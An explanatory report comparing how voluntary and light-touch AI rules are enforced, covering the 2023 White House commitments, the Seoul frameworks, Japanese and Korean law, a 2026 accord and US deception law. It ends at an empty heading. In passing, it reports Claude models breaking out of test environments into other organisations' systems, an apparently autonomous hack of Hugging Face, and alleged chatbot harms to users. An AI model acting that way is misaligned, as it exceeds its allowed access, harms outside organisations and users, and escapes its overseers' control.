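# Enforcement of voluntary and light-touch AI rules compared with other technology regulation

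## Voluntary rules, light-touch rules and what enforcement consists of

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) vary widely in strength. The weakest are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make and that carry no penalty of their own. Light-touch rules are binding, but they mainly require disclosure or require a company to follow its own plan, with small penalties or little supervision. Stricter statutes carry large fines. The strongest rules in common use require approval before sale, as with new medicines, which a company may not market until a regulator has reviewed evidence that they are safe. Voluntary commitments and light-touch rules make up most of what governs frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

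A rule's strictness on paper is a poor guide to how far it constrains anyone, because a statute can go unused for years and a promise can bind fairly well if outsiders can check it and act on a breach. Judging a rule therefore requires looking at its enforcement, meaning everything that imposes consequences for a breach or gets it corrected.

### From promise to approval

In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The companies said they would keep these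 commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody undid the commitments, so they formally remained in place.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are also promises. But each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework that explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Once a framework is published, outsiders can check the company's conduct against it.

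Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 goes a step beyond voluntary rules because it is a statute, but it has no penalties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, includes fines, but the government has put them on hold. California's SB 53, in force since the same month, makes the safety framework a legal duty for the largest developers. The EU AI Act goes further, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce its duties for general-purpose models since August 2026. Even the EU law does not require official approval before a general-purpose model is released.

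Maximum fines differ widely between jurisdictions. They are $1 million in California and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million in the EU, according to a comparison prepared for a Japanese government working group and reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, 3 per cent is $300 million. In South Korea, the maximum fine for failing to label AI-generated content is 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to the payments news outlet PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. These fines are for different breaches, so they do not rank the laws exactly, but the gaps are so wide that this makes little difference.

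### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan's AI law came fully into force on 1 September 2025. Only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, is in effect addressed to companies, and none sets a penalty, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers noted in *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Article 7 obliges companies only to "cooperate with measures implemented by the government", in the wording of the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. Article 16 lets the government gather information, look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice. The closest thing to a sanction is bad publicity, since the government may also publish relevant information, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*.

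Japan's government deliberately left strict rules and penalties out of the AI Promotion Act because the country had low rates of AI investment and adoption and it wanted to attract developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The expert panel behind the law had advised in December 2024 that legal rules should cover only what companies could not be expected to do voluntarily, as reported in Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). The panel did want the law to include a way to ask companies in Japan and abroad for information.

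The working group's outline for revising the law, dated 18 November 2026, records that some businesses did not cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. The outline does not name the businesses or identify the inquiries, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was a serious refusal or a missed questionnaire. The working group cited the lack of cooperation as a limit of the present system.

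Japan's AI law has no penalties. On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill to add them, which the government wants to finalise early and submit to parliament, according to Jiji Press in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill's duties would fall only on providers of highly capable AI that could be used for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. These providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the state's requests for information. The law would also cover foreign services in substantial use in Japan. The penalties would be "indirect", in the outline's term, meaning that a company would face one for ignoring a reporting duty or an order, but not for neglecting safety alone. 日本時事新聞 points out that the outline does not set the size of the penalties or the level of capability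 at which the duties start.

### South Korea: fines on hold

South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists the three areas it covers as high-impact AI, safety duties for high-performance AI and transparency for generative AI. Under the safety duties, a developer may have to identify, assess and reduce risks if its system took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative, for example if their total revenue the year before was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million). This gives the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is in charge of the law, someone in the country to deal with.

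The ministry has chosen not to use them yet. It is generally deferring both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, except where serious harm has occurred, such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a market guide from the US Commercial Service. Counted from the day the law took effect, the pause will last until at least late January 2027. Meanwhile, the ministry runs a help desk and has issued guidelines. A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is more critical of the pause and quotes ministry documents that describe an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

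Giving companies a year to learn new duties is reasonable, but suspending investigations as well as fines is harder to defend. If the ministry had kept investigating without issuing fines, it would know by January 2027 how many companies comply and where they fall short. Instead, it will mainly know what companies chose to ask the help desk. The fine is also small for the companies that matter most here, since 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of the revenue at which a foreign firm needs a representative.

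### Why choose a light rule, and why not

The main argument for light rules is that governments do not yet know what to require. No one has settled which tests of a model predict real harm, and a legislature that writes today's test into law may be stuck with it after it stops being useful. Voluntary commitments can be changed faster. Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that four of the signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, within five days of the White House announcement. Two months later the White House redefined which models the commitments covered, which would have required an amendment had they been law. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the commitments, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across several countries. Japan's Cabinet Office,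 in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), makes a similar case for "responsible agile governance", though it pairs voluntary steps with continual review of the law itself. Heavy rules also favour large firms, because much of the expense of compliance is the same for a firm of 20 people as for one of 20,000. This concern is strong for labelling duties that any app maker must meet, but much weaker for rules that start at 10²⁶ training operations, which few small firms could pay for.

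With a voluntary rule, however, the company judges its own compliance. It may sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do it in a way that no outsider can verify, and Wang and colleagues add that the promise can give the public the impression that something has changed. A company that finds a promise expensive can also reword or drop it without anyone's consent. The temptation is greatest when a rival is about to release a better model, which is also when the promise matters most. Even companies that mean well may struggle where a measure works only if everyone adopts it. Ee and O'Brien doubted from the start how forceful the 2023 commitments would be without legislation, and left open whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. Developers disagree about regulation. In evidence to the Japanese working group in November 2026, as 日本時事新聞 reports, Anthropic's Japanese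 arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and backed clear rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers, while Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release. Both companies have a commercial stake in the answer, so neither view should carry much weight without the argument behind it.

### The parts of enforcement

Enforcement has five parts: a duty precise enough to check, a way to detect breaches, someone who can determine that a breach took place, a sanction, and a remedy that corrects the breach. These parts depend on each other. Suppose a developer called Larkfield promises to have an outside laboratory test whether each frontier model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen before releasing it, and to hold back any model that fails. With a competitor's launch a week away, Larkfield releases its new model with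 the test half done.

If every part of enforcement works, the laboratory tells a regulator that the test was never finished. The regulator demands the records, rules that Larkfield broke its word, and fines it more than it earned by launching early. Larkfield withdraws the model until the laboratory finishes the test.

Suppose instead that Larkfield promised only "appropriate testing". Half a test may count as appropriate, so there is no clear breach to rule on. If the promise is exact but the laboratory's contract forbids it to speak, outsiders won't learn that the test stopped unless someone, such as an employee, leaks it. If Larkfield then denies the leak, theMatter remains an allegation unless some body has the power to obtain the records and decide. If a regulator can decide but cannot impose a sanction, Larkfield faces only a week of bad press, which it may accept in order to launch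 first. If the regulator can fine Larkfield but cannot order a remedy, Larkfield pays the fine and the half-tested model stays on sale.

Enforcement is weak at different points in these regimes. The 2023 commitments were weak at the first, defining compliance. Wang and colleagues found no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. Ee and O'Brien had noted a similar gap in 2023, since the commitments did not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. Japan's weak point is detection, because the state can ask companies questions but cannot compel them to answer. South Korea has written duties and fines into law but has suspended most detection for now.

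The parts of enforcement can come from different sources. A promise has no sanction of its own, but a general consumer-protection law against misleading statements (a deception law) may provide one if the promise turns out to be false.

### Five questions to put to any rule

The same five questions apply to a promise, a disclosure law or a drug regulator.

1. What does the company owe? The evidence is the text itself, including whom it covers and from what date. A fair test is whether two strangers with the same records would agree on whether the company had complied.
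2. How do breaches come to light? Look for inspections, outside audits, duties to report incidents and protection for employees who speak up, and then at how past breaches actually surfaced. If journalists found most of them, the official channels are not doing much.
3. Who can act? Statutes set out the formal powers, above all the power to compel documents. Staff numbers and budgets show whether anyone can use them.
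4. How often and how fast have they acted? This calls for a count of investigations opened, findings made and orders issued, with the time from breach to decision. In a field where a model may be obsolete within a year, a correct ruling after three years corrects very little.
5. Did conduct change? The best evidence compares companies before and after the rule, or companies under it with similar ones outside it. It is the hardest of the five to come by. Wang and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the White House signatories had done anything they would not have done anyway.

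One common mistake is to treat the number of fines as a measure of compliance. A regulator that inspects 100 companies and fines the 10 it finds in breach issues twice as many fines as one that inspects five and fines all five. Yet 90% of the companies the first regulator inspected were obeying the rule, compared with none of those the second inspected. Without the number of inspections and some idea of how the regulator chose its targets, readers can infer almost nothing about how companies behave from the total number of fines.

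The other mistake is to treat an absence of cases as proof of good conduct. If South Korea's ministry issues no fines under the AI Basic Act by the end of 2026, the reason will be its own decision to defer them, regardless of how companies behaved. Japan's law does not provide for fines. An absence of cases is informative only if someone was looking for breaches and had the power to act on them. Missing evidence of compliance does not prove a breach either. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies a zero for protecting model weights because they found no adequate public documentation from them, but a company may have sound security reasons for not describing its protections.

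## Checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Checking a commitment means turning its wording into questions with definite answers, deciding what counts as evidence, and then looking for that evidence at every company that signed. Wang and colleagues did this for the eight White House commitments of 2023, which filled only three pages.

### From eight commitments to 480 judgements

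The procedure had four steps.

1. They drew their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the commitments' own wording, with between two and seven for each commitment. One, for example, asks whether a company has outside experts red-team its models.
2. They wrote criteria for a yes. A company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, only if it names such a team and its documents show that the team has resources or authority.
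3. They gathered what each of the 16 signatories had published about itself up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, policies, technical reports and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities, limits and tests). They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
4. Two of the authors separately judged all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

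Two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement, which is modest for questions designed to have clear answers. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, and they refined their criteria as they went.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%, though Wang and colleagues give 52% in one version of their abstract and 54% in another.

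Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. But these are almost the same finding, because all six Forum members signed in July. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. Some of the Forum members' lead comes from the scoring method, which gave companies credit for sharing information simply because they were members. That explains at most two points in 30, or about 7 percentage points of the lead.

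### Model weight security, from wording to score

The commitment on model weights shows how the method works. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models. The White House text lists three measures: keeping weights in an "appropriately secure environment", running a "robust insider threat detection program", and limiting access to people whose jobs require it. Each measure became one indicator. The criteria are fairly strict, because a company gets no credit for general good practice in cloud security and has to describe protections for the weights themselves.

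Anthropic got two of the three points. It had described controls on its weights, including a rule that sensitive actions need two people, and its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third point because the framework discussed tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to weights. OpenAI also got two, for its secure research environment and an internal system that controls who can access the weights, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence of an insider threat programme. Nvidia got none. It sells insider threat detection to customers, but had not clearly said that it used such a system itself.

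The average for this commitment was 17% or 23%, depending on how Palantir, a data analytics company, is scored. The detailed tables give Palantir all three points by default because, as far as the authors knew, it does not develop frontier models. With those points, the average is 23% and ten companies have no points. The abstract's figure of 17% is based on a score of zero for Palantir, as is the count of 11 companies with no points.

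### What the scores leave open

The true average may be higher, because a company can comply and still score zero. Companies received 256 of 480 possible points. If they had in fact complied in half of the 224 cases where they received no point, the average would rise from 53% to 77%.

Hidden compliance probably doesn't explain that many of the zeros. Companies have the best excuse for secrecy on model weights, but even if every company had fully met that commitment, the average score would rise to only 61%. Forty of the zeros cannot be hidden compliance because they fall under the commitment to report publicly on models. A company that promised to publish its safety tests and didn't has broken its promise, whatever it did in private. Even if all the other zeros were hidden compliance, the average would be 92%.

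The average may also be too high. Eight of the companies did not make models that generate images or sound, so they got full marks by default for watermarking such content. Half of Palantir's 14 points were also given by default. Leaving out all default points lowers the average to about 50%. The remaining points are based on companies' own statements, which nobody audited.

The scores also can't show that the commitments caused any of the conduct. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed, and scored no companies that hadn't signed. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The automated part of the search looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in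 a task force against child sexual abuse material, for which the source dates from 2019. Scores from before July 2023, or for similar companies that never signed, would help, but the companies most willing to sign were probably already planning to do most of what the White House asked.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because companies promised to produce a safety framework by a set date. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The UK government last added names to its official web page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

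A few weeks after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some of them may have missed the deadline by days or weeks, since the count was made after it. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

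IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. xAI had published only a draft. The compliance rate is 70% if IBM and Samsung count as compliant, and 55% if they do not and xAI's draft is also rejected. The rates differ because the commitment, though concrete, did not specify what a framework had to contain.

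Companies do worse when judged on the content of their frameworks than on whether they published one. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded nine days after the deadline that most of the original 16 had not met every part of the pledge. These included Meta, although it had published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined content in much more detail, scoring the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria.

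Two of the companies that missed the deadline still had not published a framework in June 2026, almost 16 months later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) as having signed the commitments without publishing one.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental", without publishing anything about safety testing. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Six days later Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics said Google had violated its promises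 to the White House and at Seoul. Google published a model card only after the release.

In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the government's UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But the institute did not have access to the model before its release.

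Whether this was a breach depends on whether an "experimental" version counts as a release and on how late a safety report can be. Google's position looks weak on the first point, because the label does nothing to reduce the risk once anyone can use the model for free. Google has a stronger case on the second, since the Seoul text doesn't specify a number of days and fair-minded readers could disagree about whether a gap of some weeks breaks it. The lawmakers seem to have recognised this problem, because their letter asked Google to commit to a timetable for future reports.

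A yes-or-no checklist misses delays in reporting. Wang and colleagues gave Google six of seven points for public reporting, based on an older model, Gemini 1.0. Under their criteria, a report published weeks after a model's release earns the same point as one published the same day. Anyone repeating the exercise should record the dates of both the document and the release.

### Expert grades instead of a checklist

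The AI Safety Index takes a different approach. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers, most of them university researchers in machine learning or AI governance, read files of evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

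- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Reviewers give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters and judge against an absolute standard, so every company could fail. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

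It also draws on more kinds of evidence, including press investigations, lawsuits and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. The survey can settle matters that public documents leave open. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A search of public documents would have scored this as a zero without showing whether OpenAI had an unpublished requirement.

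Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety.

The reviewers also warned that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

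Retreats like these can mislead anyone who scores compliance. If a company promises to pause at some threshold, deletes the promise, and later passes the threshold without pausing, a check against its current framework finds no breach, and the company scores better than if it had left the promise in place. Frameworks change often enough for this to matter. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's since September 2023, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher and issued since February 2026. Many revisions are surely harmless, and some add duties, but a checker still needs to keep every version, judge conduct against the one in force at the time, and report deleted promises separately.

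### Where the two methods disagree

Only four companies appear in both exercises.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | AI Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

The order is similar, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. This is probably due more to what each method counts than to the 18 months between the two assessments. Five of the six points that Anthropic missed on the White House commitments were for broad social aims such as privacy, education and public understanding of AI, most of which the index barely covers.

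The larger disagreement is about how good the companies are. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 100% for red-teaming on the White House commitments, but only a C+ for risk assessment in the index. The reviewers at the Future of Life Institute marked companies down for things the White House never asked for. None of the nine companies had run trials on its current flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Both results can be right, because a company can fully keep an undemanding promise and still fall well short of what experts consider safe.

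The methods also differ in how they treat conduct that contradicts a commitment. Wang and colleagues credited any real step towards a commitment, whatever else the company was doing. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A reviewer for the index, by contrast, called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. Here the index seems closer to what most people mean by protecting children.

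The checklist is better, though, for the narrower question of whether a company kept its word, because readers can inspect and dispute each of its 480 judgements. The index's reviewers grade confidentially, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. The index also reflects the institute's own views. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. No company had promised to do either, and a company that opposes a prohibition may lose marks for saying so.

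Both methods have the basic problem of relying on companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Its entry for Anthropic under the Seoul commitments, "substantially implemented", comes from Anthropic's survey response.

### Writing promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be worded precisely, with a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protecting children" does not meet this standard. The Seoul promise of a framework partly meets it, since it specifies a document and a date but no minimum content.

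Commitments should also fit what each company does. It made little sense to ask Palantir to guard the weights of frontier models, because it does not develop any. The White House did better in 2024 with commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms.

The third lesson is that the public should be able to verify compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report, six months after signing, on what it did about each commitment. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its promises to its actions. Such pages help outsiders find the evidence, but the companies' claims still need checking. Salesforce, for instance, counted a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws toward its commitments, without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta counted publicly releasing information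 about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments. The researchers rejected both claims.

Even with better wording, the results would still depend on scoring choices. Every indicator in the White House study has the same weight, so helping citizens understand AI counts as much as testing whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build. If each of the eight commitments had equal weight instead, the average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google. Strict criteria can also deny credit for relevant work. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI did not qualify because it covered what AI can do but not its nature, limits and effects.

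The most serious risk arises once companies start to care about their scores. When the only evidence is what a company publishes, the easiest way to score higher is to publish more, and a firm with a large policy staff can do that without changing how it builds or tests a model. Random checks of the underlying records would guard against this, but none of these scorers had the right to see those records.

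## Finding what could make a voluntary commitment bind

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls, something the researchers who scored the 2023 commitments could not do. The promise includes an external auditor, an outside body that checks a company's conduct against a standard and reports its findings. But the promise is voluntary, so whether it binds the companies depends largely on what would happen to one that broke it.

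### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. Four of the six are chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Greg Brockman, its president, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four "layers" that each company should set up:

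1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
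4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to see that problems are fixed.

Recent testing incidents prompted the language on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

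Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text. Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). A company writing its own rule has little reason to include a penalty, though this doesn't discredit the text, since companies draft many sound technical standards.

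The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
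| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last item is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. The sequence is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against, and its board may review compliance before the auditor has reported anything.

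### Putting the five questions to the accord

The accord defines some of a company's duties more clearly than others. Two strangers with the same records would agree on whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but they might well disagree on whether its controls were "robust", the accord's word for the first layer. Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer that released a half-tested model, set up a control to look for dangerous biology answers in one conversation out of every 10,000, the control would pass as long as it did that. Wheeler (2026) makes the same complaint more generally in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact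 is not enough*, arguing that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

A breach might not become public, because the auditor reports to the board and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. The December dates add only an announcement of each company's roadmap, and the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline without the public learning anything about its controls. One recent failure came to light through the press. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, recounts a New York Times story published on the day of the signing. The Times reported, from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

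Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They can ask questions and call meetings, but the accord gives them no power to demand records or impose a penalty. Their task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has only 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. That date is less than two weeks after the last deadline.

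Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but nothing in the four layers lets Google see Meta's audit, so rivals would have to police each other using only public information.

The remaining two questions, on the record of action and on changed conduct, cannot be answered yet because the first deadline has not passed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that companies had already taken or committed to some of the promised steps. External audits look like the best place to find a change, since the AI Safety Index reviewers found in July that almost no company had a truly independent review of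 its safety tests. Anyone measuring the accord's effect should record now which of the six companies already have an auditor, then check in January whether each has named one, what the auditor may examine, and whether its contract lets it speak publicly.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It is weaker on dates. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Google and Meta, which signed in Washington, did not join, and neither did the US or China. The incident alerts could still be useful because the White House accord as signed has no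 equivalent.

### Deception law

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that uses a false safety promise to sell something. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), it must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that the misleading point was important enough to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can sue under its statute, but state attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, many of which also let consumers sue.

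Whether a promise can be enforced depends heavily on its wording. "We test every model with an outside laboratory before release" describes a practice, so records can show it to be false. "We are committed to robust controls" is close to ordinary boasting, which courts tend to excuse. A promise about the future is even harder to enforce, because a company can honestly change its plans. The December deadlines help because a company that announces in January that it has hired an independent auditor is stating a fact. The accord's own text may help too. Its signatories wrote of developing technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and a state lawyer could quote that line to argue that the companies expected customers to rely on the accord.

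The FTC has used this law against AI sellers. In 2024 it brought and settled a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. The case concerned an inflated claim of ability, not a safety commitment. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it gets an order to stop and can seek civil penalties if the company breaks that order.

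The FTC's independence is another worry. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the agency's chairman helps lead the White House task force. The official best placed to bring a deception case therefore also works on a programme that needs the companies' cooperation. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

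State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and many can seek civil penalties for a first offence. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

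The states still have to prove their case, but it is the most serious test so far of whether a general claim of safety can be enforced against a leading developer. The case would not settle how the law treats promises about catastrophic risk. Deception law is well suited to a parent who chose ChatGPT for a child because it was supposed to be safe. But a customer who used Larkfield's model to write letters lost nothing when the company skipped its pathogen test, and might have bought the model anyway. Most of the people at risk from the skipped test are not customers.

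People may have other claims if they are harmed. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, filed in San Francisco under California's computer-fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the incident's autonomous nature does not excuse the company. Plaintiffs can bring this kind of suit even if the company promised nothing, but they must show an injury, so it cannot correct a skipped test that caused no harm.

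### Government contracts

A government agency can make a voluntary commitment binding by writing it into a contract. To withhold payment or end the contract, the agency then has to show only that the company broke a term. The False Claims Act may also apply if the company knowingly makes a false statement of compliance to get paid and the falsehood mattered to the payment. The act lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, which gives employees a reason to report breaches that auditors have not found. The accord itself provides none of these remedies because it is not a supply contract.

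The best-known clash over an AI contract was about the terms on which Anthropic would provide AI for classified systems, and had little to do with a broken safety promise. Anthropic tried to negotiate those terms, and since February 2026 the Department of Defense has fought the company, including in federal court, to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The government clearly has leverage as a buyer, but it may use that leverage to seek fewer restrictions on a model as easily as more tests.

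### Investor disclosure law

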